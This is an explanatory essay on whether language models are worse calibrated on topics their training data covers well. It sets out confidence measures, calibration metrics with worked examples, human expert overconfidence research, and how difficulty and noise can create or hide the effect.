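# Are language models more overconfident on the topics their training data covers best?

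## What would it mean for calibration to be worse on familiar topics?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from a very large body of writing called their training data. When a model answers a factual question, it also has a confidence, stated or unstated, which is the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Training data covers some subjects, such as well-known films or the programming language Python, much more than others. Some studies suggest that human experts are overconfident in their own fields, though one might expect a model to be best calibrated on the subjects its training data covers most.

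Worse calibration on familiar topics is a practical worry because nobody checks everything a chatbot writes, and users have the least apparent reason to check the topics it seems to know best. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and to recheck right answers that sound hesitant. How confident an answer sounds is probably not the only influence. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and let them search the web freely. Participants' prior trust in chatbots affected whether they checked more than any feature of the answer did. Some checked regardless, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The experiment did not vary how familiar the subject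 was, but it suggests that many users will not notice where a model is overconfident.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(a \mid q)=P(w_1 \mid q)\times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1)\times\cdots\times P(w_n \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

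Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the answer's tokens. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average the token probabilities instead. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.36. The geometric mean, which Kim and Kang (2026) use in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, is 0.60. The arithmetic mean, which Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) use in *Popular but Wrong*, is 0.65. All three measures are called token probability.

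Verbalized confidence is simpler to obtain, because the researcher just asks the model for a number. It is also the kind of confidence a user can see. But it tends to be coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate people's age at death and state their confidence in each estimate. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did so in 61.1%.

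The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and see how often the answers agree. If $\hat a$ is the most common answer among $K$ samples, then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for each sample that gives $\hat a$ and 0 for each that does not. Seven matching answers out of ten make 70%. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores 100%, which is the obvious weakness. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement with verbalized confidence in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With two samples per question, verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on average in mathematics, in the sciences and in the humanities. A plain average of the two signals beat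 either alone.

These readings can differ widely for the same answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They held every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. After the bare question, the mean token probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the mean was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. So the same answers look underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. In 8 combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether token probability or verbalized confidence was better calibrated.

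Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence better tracks correctness. On medical questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that token probability did better in every model tested. Michael and colleagues, using other questions and three models, found stated confidence slightly better. Comparing calibration on familiar and obscure topics therefore means little unless the researcher measures confidence the same way for both.

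### Ten questions worked by hand

Suppose a model answers five questions about a familiar topic and five about an obscure one. It gives 100% confidence to each answer on the familiar topic and gets four right. It gives 30% confidence to each answer on the obscure one and gets two right.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

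$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

Mean confidence here is 65% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points overall. A negative value would mean underconfidence. The overall figure is small because the model is overconfident by 20 points on the familiar topic and underconfident by 10 on the obscure one, and the two partly cancel.

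Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The example has two occupied bins, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that its value also depends on the choice of bins.

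The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

The four correct answers at 100% add nothing to the total, and the wrong one adds 1. At 30%, each correct answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one adds 0.09. The total is 1 + 0.98 + 0.27 = 2.25, and almost half of it comes from the one wrong answer at 100%. Dividing by ten gives 0.225.

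None of this directly measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as betting that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The paper's example has six correct and four incorrect answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for coin-flipping.

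Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the confidence.

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on familiar, 30% on obscure | +5 points | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% on familiar, 40% on obscure | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Changing the confidence levels to 80% and 40% fully corrects calibration and leaves discrimination unchanged, because the answers are still ranked in the same order. Giving every answer 60% is just as well calibrated but provides no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant 60% to make this point. The last two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

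The example's AUROC of 0.71 comes entirely from the difference between topics, which can mislead any comparison of topics. Within each topic, the model gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't show which of the five familiar answers is wrong. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a more extreme case in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and an estimator whose confidence depended only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

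Real models are not much better at discrimination than that. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

### Measuring how much text a topic has

Data coverage means the amount of training text that bears on a question. Outsiders cannot measure it for most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training data was among the subjects they were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5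 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the evidence comes mostly from outside researchers, who use stand-ins for coverage.

Popularity is the common stand-in for how much training text covers a person, place or work. Wikipedia page views count how often people look a subject up, which reflects curiosity more than the amount of text about it. The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject is more stable, and Ni and colleagues use it for films, songs, basketball players and the answers to questions about them.

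Popularity describes one thing at a time, but a factual question usually joins two, such as a film and its director. Co-occurrence counts the documents that mention both. Ni and colleagues counted them in Wikipedia, and of the three counts they compared, co-occurrence correlated most strongly with whether models answered correctly. It is still a rough measure, because a page can mention a film and its producer many times without mentioning who directed it.

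Familiarity has to be measured differently for whole domains. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), named after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, estimates the rarity of 37 programming languages from three rankings: use on the code-hosting site GitHub, a popularity list from the engineering society IEEE, and the TIOBE index. These rankings show the order of the languages but not how much text each one has, so the second-place language could have half as much as the first, or a tenth.

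Counting how often a topic appears in the training text would be the best way to measure its familiarity. This is possible only for the few models whose developers release that text, and a search for exact names still misses paraphrases and variant spellings.

### Three versions of the claim

"Calibration is worse on familiar topics" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

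The domain version compares whole fields, such as Python with COBOL, or popular medicine with a minor branch of law. One can test it by computing overconfidence or ECE for each field and checking whether the value rises with coverage. But fields also differ in other ways, such as whether they require recall or several steps of reasoning, so a gap between them may have nothing to do with how much text the model saw.

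The question version compares questions of the same kind within one field. For example, a researcher could ask a model who directed each of a thousand films, sort the films by fame, and compare the model's overconfidence on the most and least famous ones. This removes many of the differences between fields. It can also reveal results that the domain version would hide, since a densely covered field like cinema includes many films that hardly anyone has written about.

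In the wrong-answer version, the claim is that wrong answers naming something famous carry more confidence than wrong answers naming something obscure. This can be true of a model that is perfectly calibrated on famous names. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that name celebrated directors, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right. It gives another 100 that name little-known directors, each with 60% confidence, and 40 are right. Its wrong answers carry 90% confidence when they name celebrated directors and 60% when they name little-known ones, so the claim is true. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated on the celebrated directors and overconfident by 20 points on the little-known ones.

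Another reason to keep the wrong-answer version separate is that a model can give a famous answer to a question about something obscure. When Ni and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the birthplaces of basketball players, the median player in the questions it got wrong had an entry in 7 Wikipedia language editions. The median city it named had entries in 186, compared with 75 for the median true birthplace. These mistakes would count as obscure in a study that sorts by the question and as famous in one that sorts by the answer.

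A rival prediction to the domain and question versions is that calibration is worse where training text is sparse. Accuracy and confidence can both fall as coverage thins out under either view, but the two views differ on which falls faster. In the ten-question example, accuracy dropped by 40 points from the familiar topic to the obscure one and confidence dropped by 70, so the model was overconfident only on the familiar topic. Had confidence dropped only from 90% to 70%, the model would have been overconfident by 10 points on the familiar topic and by 30 on the obscure one.

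There is good evidence that confidence can fall more slowly than accuracy as a task gets harder. In the age-at-death task of Michael and colleagues, models guessed an age and gave the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years of the truth. When the margin shrank from 20 years to 1, the actual probability of success fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, while mean confidence fell only from 80.5% to 34.2%. The topic stayed the same throughout, so the result reflects difficulty, not coverage. But sparsely covered topics are often difficult too, which gives some support to the rival prediction that models are more overconfident on those topics. Consistent with that prediction, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports more overconfidence in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript.

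## Are human experts more overconfident in their own fields?

The idea that knowing a field well might worsen calibration in it comes from research on people, which has had mixed results. Experts usually get more answers right than novices. In some experiments they are still overconfident in their own field, in others they are about as overconfident as everyone else, and a few professions are very well calibrated. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked people to judge and whom they counted as an expert.

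### More information and more knowledge

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp ran the best-known experiment. His 32 participants, eight of them clinical psychologists, read a young man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him and gave their confidence. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, participants were 33% confident on average after the first part and got 26% of the answers right, when guessing would have given 20%. After the fourth part, they were 53% confident and got 28% right. Overconfidence rose from 7 percentage points to 25, and by the end more than 90% of the participants were overconfident.

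Oskamp's result is striking but narrow, because his main comparison is between less and more information about one patient, not between a psychologist's own field and an unfamiliar one. It shows that reading more can raise people's confidence even when it barely helps them answer the questions.

Twelve years later, in "Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?", Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that they do, up to a point. People who had almost nothing to go on were very overconfident. When asked whether European or Asian children had made a set of drawings, they got 53% right with a mean confidence of 68%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed as accuracy rose to about 80%, and above that people tended to be underconfident. Training people on an unfamiliar task also improved their accuracy and calibration. The novices were the overconfident ones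 in this work, but high accuracy can mean that people know a lot or that the questions are easy, and noise in confidence judgments can produce a similar pattern by itself.

### Knowing the field but not the text

Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, tested the same people on texts inside and outside their field. They recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin who had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory. Each participant read 16 short texts on physics and 16 on music. For each text, participants rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge whether an inference from it was true, then marked one such inference as true or false.

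What Glenberg and Epstein call calibration is discrimination in the sense used here. A rating from 1 to 6 is not a probability, so nobody can subtract accuracy from it to get overconfidence. They took all pairs of texts that differed both in a reader's confidence and in whether the reader's answer was correct, and computed

$$G=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the reader was more confident about the text answered correctly, and $D$ is the number in which the reader was more confident about the other. With ties left out, AUROC equals $(1+G)/2$.

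On average $G$ was 0.06 for music and 0.02 for physics, neither distinguishable from zero. But people who had studied more physics were worse at telling which physics texts they had understood. For someone with an average number of music courses and no physics courses, the fitted model predicts a $G$ of 0.32 on the physics texts, or an AUROC of about 0.66. With an average number of physics courses as well, the prediction drops to 0.02, or about 0.51. The corresponding decline for music was small and not statistically significant. These readers had taken two or three physics courses on average, so "expert" overstates their training.

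Glenberg and Epstein's explanation is that people who think of themselves as physics students assume they understand physics and rate their confidence accordingly, without assessing each physics text. To test this, they replaced each person's actual confidence ratings with two numbers, one for all the physics texts and one for all the music texts, calculated only from the courses that person had taken. Over all 32 texts, these artificial ratings gave a $G$ of 0.22, against 0.20 for the real ones, so readers' confidence predicted their results no better than their course records did. Similarly, the whole AUROC in the previous section's ten-question example came from the difference between topics.

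The result that looks worst for experts comes from asking participants to predict their success before seeing the question. When they rated their confidence after answering, $G$ rose to 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics, and it no longer depended on how many courses they had taken. Researchers usually measure a language model's confidence in an answer it has already produced, which is closer to the later rating.

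### Being an expert and feeling like one

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them invented. People who rated their financial knowledge highly claimed to know more of the invented financial terms, whatever their actual knowledge. The link between self-rated knowledge and this overclaiming was specific to the field, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. Warning participants that some terms were invented did not weaken the link, which counts against the idea that they were just trying to look good. In the last study, the researchers raised some participants' opinion of their geographical knowledge, and those participants then claimed to know more places that do not exist.

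That last experiment is the strongest part of the case, since it changed how expert people felt without teaching them anything useful about the places. But it supports a claim about self-image, and real knowledge seems to have the opposite effect. Nine years later, the same three researchers combined 17 of their own studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed in it. They found the same when they compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and in an experiment that manipulated expertise. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who thought of themselves as experts. Knowledgeable people also judged the terms more automatically, while those who knew less deliberated more and may have persuaded themselves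 that they recognised things that did not exist.

So a study that measures only self-rated expertise can find that experts overclaim more, while a study that tests knowledge finds that they overclaim less. Both findings can be true of the same people, because someone can rate their knowledge highly and also know a lot.

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations. People were often surprised at how little they had understood. Participants with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar but overrated themselves on topics from their college major. In a third experiment, Fisher and Keil traced this to forgetting, because graduates had not noticed how much detail they had lost since their studies. A degree shows what someone once knew, so the result may partly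 reflect lost expertise. The task is also unusual, since writing a full explanation exposes gaps that a multiple-choice question would miss.

### Surer of right answers and of wrong ones

The claim that experts are more overconfident in their own fields has better support when it is limited to wrong answers. Glenberg and Epstein describe a 1981 experiment by Bradley in which undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects and then took a short test on each. The students scored higher on the subjects they had ranked higher, so their rankings were somewhat accurate, but they were also more confident in their wrong answers on those subjects.

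*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment with nonexperts. One question asked whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true (it doesn't). The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong answers.

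These findings fit together once overconfidence is split into its parts. If $a$ is accuracy, $c_r$ is mean confidence in right answers and $c_w$ is mean confidence in wrong ones, then

$$\text{overconfidence}=(1-a)\,c_w-a\,(1-c_r)$$

The first term is the confidence placed in wrong answers, and the second is the confidence missing from right ones. Invented figures show how an expert can be more confident when wrong and still less overconfident:

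| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 75% | 70% | 73% | +13 points |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | +7 points |

The expert is more confident when wrong but gives half as many wrong answers. *The Overconfidence Game*, an article from the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, likewise attributes the real experts' lower overconfidence to their getting more answers right.

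It is less certain that the experts were better calibrated. *Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Dinerstein, 2024) reports that their advantage disappeared once Han and Dunning adjusted for how difficult the questions were, and that the experts then showed more overconfidence than the public. The adjustment matters because the same questions are easier for an expert, and people are generally less overconfident on easy questions. Whether to make it is debatable, since finding the questions easier is a large part of being an expert. The unadjusted figure describes the climate scientist a client would actually consult, but the adjusted figure is more useful for asking whether expertise itself distorts confidence.

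### Better estimates with narrower intervals

People can also express uncertainty as a range. Someone might be 90% sure that a company has between 2,000 and 5,000 employees. If people were calibrated, nine in ten such ranges would contain the true value, but only about half do.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego questions about both the technology industry and the university. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These differences offset each other, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

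A simple model shows why. Suppose a person's estimates miss the truth by normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each range extends a distance $w$ on either side of the estimate. Then

$$\text{hit rate}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of $w$ to $\sigma$ matters. A hit rate of 50% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.67, and 90% needs about 1.64. If experts halve both their errors and their ranges, they still hit the truth half the time. Had they halved their errors and kept the novices' wider ranges, they would have hit it 82% of the time. On this model experts use their better knowledge to be more precise, and have none left over for being better calibrated.

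A client may well prefer a narrow range near the truth to a wide one, even if both miss equally often, because the narrow range is often more useful. But in a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues found that both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

### What feedback changes

Weather forecasters are the standard example of calibrated experts. *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a review of the research, cites Murphy and Winkler's work on forecasters and Keren's on bridge players as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. Few professions offer this kind of practice, and the review notes that life rarely provides such prompt and clear feedback.

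Lawyers also make predictions regularly. In a Dutch survey, 90% of criminal lawyers said they forecast the outcomes of at least some of their cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared how likely lawyers across the United States thought they were to achieve their goals in real cases with what later happened. But the lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. A case can take years, and its result may depend on things that have little to do with the original forecast, so even a lawyer who remembers the forecast can learn little from it.

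Journal editors may be in an even worse position. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, showed 48 editors and editorial board members short descriptions of management research and asked them which of four tiers of journal had published it. They were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Their career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. An editor has judged hundreds of papers, but nothing like the next day's weather shows which judgments were wrong. However, journal tier is only a rough measure of quality, so some of the editors' wrong answers may have been reasonable disagreements.

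Comparing professions can't prove that feedback is responsible, since rain may be easier to predict than the outcome of a trial. Experiments on readers provide some further evidence. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, found that readers seemed to judge how familiar they were with a text's subject instead of what they had learned from the text. Their judgments improved when they took a pretest that let them see how well they were doing.

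### What the human accounts predict for a language model

Glenberg and Epstein's self-classification account is the easiest to apply to language models. A model that judged answers by their field would give high and nearly uniform confidence to everything it wrote about Python. The account therefore predicts poor discrimination within familiar fields. It makes no definite prediction about overconfidence there, since uniform confidence can still match average accuracy. To apply their test to a model, a researcher could replace each confidence value with the average for its field and recompute AUROC over all the fields together. If AUROC stayed the same, the individual values would add no discrimination beyond what the field averages provide.

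The overclaiming studies suggest that familiarity and knowledge have opposite effects on overconfidence. If the same holds for language models, a model should be more confident on questions it cannot answer when the subject looks familiar, but among equally familiar subjects it should invent less about those it has learned more about. Cases where a model recognises a name but lacks the fact asked for could be used to study this, and invented terms from well-covered and poorly covered fields would test it directly. Fisher and Keil's account predicts overconfidence about the obscure details of heavily covered subjects, which a model has read about but not retained. That prediction is less certain because it assumes that a model keeps something like a graduate's sense of having once studied a subject after losing the detail.

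If models behaved like McKenzie's experts, they would be about equally overconfident however well their training data covered a topic. More text on a topic would make their answers more accurate but also more specific, such as an exact year instead of a decade. Specific answers are easier to get wrong, which would offset the gain in accuracy.

Feedback during training should make a model best calibrated on the subjects its training data covers best, which is the opposite of the original claim. The model predicts each token, and the training procedure immediately corrects it against the token that follows. No forecaster gets feedback that fast or that often, and well-covered subjects supply the most of it. But this feedback concerns what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If a misconception is common in the training text, the procedure rewards the model for predicting it.

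Gong and colleagues offer some evidence that feedback on the judgment itself improves calibration. They trained small models on about 2,100 to 5,600 research descriptions per field, each labelled with the tier of journal that had published it. One of them, a version of GPT-4.1-nano, had an average ECE of 0.092 across eight social sciences. GPT-5.5, without that training, was right about 32% of the time and had an ECE of 0.626, almost all of it from overconfidence. The trained model was also far more accurate, and the two models differ in other ways, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference in ECE.

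The analogy with human experts deserves only limited weight. People have motives for overconfidence that models may lack, such as protecting a reputation or avoiding the embarrassment of saying "I don't know". Overconfidence doesn't seem to require these motives, though, since the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. More seriously, most of the human studies compare experts with other people, who may differ in how freely they express confidence, whereas the question about language models concerns one system answering on different topics. The closest human equivalents are two experiments that tested the same people inside and outside their own field. One found worse discrimination within people's own field before they saw the questions, and the other found equal overconfidence inside and outside it.

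## How can differences in difficulty create or hide the effect?

The same questions are easier for an expert than for a novice, which is one reason the human studies are hard to compare. Comparisons between topics have the same problem, because models usually get more answers right on topics their training data covers well, and accuracy affects measures of overconfidence whether or not familiarity does. Difficulty can therefore create a gap in measured overconfidence between familiar and obscure topics by itself, or hide one that familiarity creates.

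### The ceiling

Confidence cannot go above 100%, so overconfidence can never exceed the error rate. A model that gets 95% of questions about famous films right can be overconfident by at most 5 points, even if it is certain of every answer. If it gets only 30% right on obscure films, it can be overconfident by 70 points. With $a$ for accuracy,

$$-a\le\text{overconfidence}\le 1-a$$

The range is narrower for questions with two options, the format psychologists have used most, because anyone who picks one of two answers should be at least 50% confident in it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that people who get half of such questions right cannot be underconfident, and people who get them all right cannot be overconfident.

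Results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, show how much a difference in difficulty can affect overconfidence. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, its mean confidence was 88.8% and its accuracy was 33.7%, so it was overconfident by 55 points. On school science questions, its mean confidence was 94.5% and its accuracy was 91.1%, so it was overconfident by 3 points. Even if it had been completely certain of every science answer, it would have been overconfident by only 9 points.

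But on easy topics, a model's confidence can also fall well below its accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered 98.1% of the same science questions correctly with a mean confidence of 82.7%, and its ECE was 0.15. A high ECE on a familiar topic may therefore mean that the model is underconfident.

### Points or ratios

Suppose a model is 97% confident on a well-covered topic and gets 90% right. On a sparsely covered topic, it is 65% confident and gets 30% right. It is overconfident by 7 points on the first and 35 on the second, so its calibration looks much worse where training data is sparse.

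The ranking flips if one instead compares the ratio of actual to implied errors. On the familiar topic, the stated confidence implies that 3% of answers are wrong, but 10% are, which is 3.3 times as many. On the sparse topic, it implies that 35% are wrong, but 70% are, which is twice as many.

| Measure | Familiar topic | Sparse topic | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 7 points | 35 points | Sparse |
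| True errors divided by stated errors | 3.3 | 2.0 | Familiar |
| Share of the maximum possible overconfidence | 70% | 50% | Familiar |
| Stated odds of being right divided by true odds | 3.6 | 4.3 | Sparse |

Dividing overconfidence by its ceiling looks like a neutral correction, but it amounts to choosing the error ratio. With $c$ for mean confidence,

$$\frac{c-a}{1-a}=1-\frac{1-c}{1-a}$$

and the fraction on the right is stated errors over true errors. Odds are another common way to correct for the ends of the scale, and here they agree with percentage points.

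The appropriate measure depends on how people use the answers. Someone who reads everything the model writes will find 7 more errors per hundred answers than the model's confidence implies on the familiar topic, and 35 more on the sparse one. Someone who accepts an answer only if its stated risk of error is below 5% will accept the familiar answers and reject the sparse ones. The familiar topic is more dangerous for that person, because one in ten accepted answers is wrong. Overconfidence is normally measured as the difference in percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and a researcher who switches to ratios after seeing the results can get either conclusion from the same data.

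### Looking only at the mistakes

The wrong-answer version of the claim is especially easy to misread. Take a perfectly calibrated model that answers 100 questions on each of two topics:

| | Familiar topic | Sparse topic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with 95% confidence | 80 (4 wrong) | 0 |
| Questions answered with 70% confidence | 20 (6 wrong) | 20 (6 wrong) |
| Questions answered with 20% confidence | 0 | 80 (64 wrong) |
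| Mean confidence and accuracy | 90% | 30% |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 80% | 24% |

The wrong answers on the familiar topic carry more than three times as much confidence, although the model is overconfident on neither topic. The reason is that a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong at 95%, and it gives 95% mostly on topics it knows. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, the expected average over a calibrated model's wrong answers is

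$$c_w=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

which is generally higher where the model's confidence is higher.

This weakens some of the evidence about people. Perfectly calibrated people could make the same confident mistakes as Bradley's students and Han and Dunning's experts. To tell whether confident mistakes reflect miscalibration, we also need to count the correct answers given with the same confidence. Four mistakes in 80 answers given with 95% confidence are what we would expect from a calibrated person, while four in ten would suggest overconfidence.

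Selection can also happen when researchers choose the questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, and a question is surprising when sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Juslin and colleagues collected 130 sets of results on two-option general knowledge questions. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had not done this or had not reported it. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 and 9 percentage points respectively.

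Harder questions explain part of that difference but probably not all of it. When Juslin and colleagues compared only question sets with the same low accuracy, averaging 65%, overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the others. A benchmark for language models that kept only the questions earlier models had got wrong would have the same bias. Filtering popular topics more strictly, because models answered too many of those questions correctly, could make models look overconfident on familiar topics.

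### Noise and the hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 results are the classic example. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that on two-option questions, people are generally overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% correct and underconfident when they get more. Topics with sparse training data are usually harder, so under this pattern models should be more overconfident on them even if coverage has no effect of its own.

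Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, influentially argued that random error can produce such patterns. One line of research had grouped people's judgments by the true probability of an event and found them too cautious, while another had grouped them by stated probability and found them too confident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which each stated probability is a true judgment plus random error.

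In an invented example, a model answers equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions, each with two options. It gets 50% of the hard ones right by guessing, 75% of the medium ones and all of the easy ones. At each level of difficulty, a third of its stated confidences match its accuracy, a third are 25 points too high and a third are 25 points too low, except that it never states a confidence below 50% or above 100%.

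| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by difficulty: accuracy | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Sorted by difficulty: mean confidence | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| Sorted by confidence: stated confidence | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Sorted by confidence: accuracy | 58% | 75% | 92% |

The model's mean confidence and accuracy are both 75% overall, but it is overconfident by 8 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 8 on the easy ones. If its answers are grouped by confidence instead, it is overconfident by 8 points when it reports certainty and underconfident by 8 when it reports 50% confidence.

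If the easy questions are mostly about familiar topics, two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from noise in this model. One who compares topics would find overconfidence on those with little training data. Another who looks at answers given with complete certainty would find overconfidence in a group of answers mostly about familiar topics.

What counts as noise is less clear in a language model. Ariely and colleagues write that in people, the error can arise while someone forms an opinion or turns it into a number, and that it varies from one occasion to the next. Michael and colleagues turned off random sampling for every model except o3, so most of their models should give nearly the same number each time. But confidence that is always too high on one question and too low on another affects the averages in much the same way as random error. One could look for such errors by rewording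 each question several times and averaging the confidence across versions. If the errors depend on the wording, averaging should reduce the overconfidence among the most confident answers.

### How much of the effect is real?

Juslin and colleagues agreed that such errors matter and argued that psychologists had accepted the hard-easy effect uncritically for too long. They distinguished measurement error from a more lasting kind of regression, in which confidence remains too high in the same hard domains even when measured repeatedly. They also described a problem that can occur without any error in confidence.

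Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy puts accuracy on both axes. Suppose a model is truly 75% accurate and 75% confident on every topic, but by luck it gets 80% right on one topic's test and 70% on another's. It will look underconfident by 5 percentage points on the first and overconfident by 5 on the second, so the plot will slope downward even though its true overconfidence is zero on both. With 50 questions per topic, the standard error of the model's measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points, so chance differences of this size are normal.

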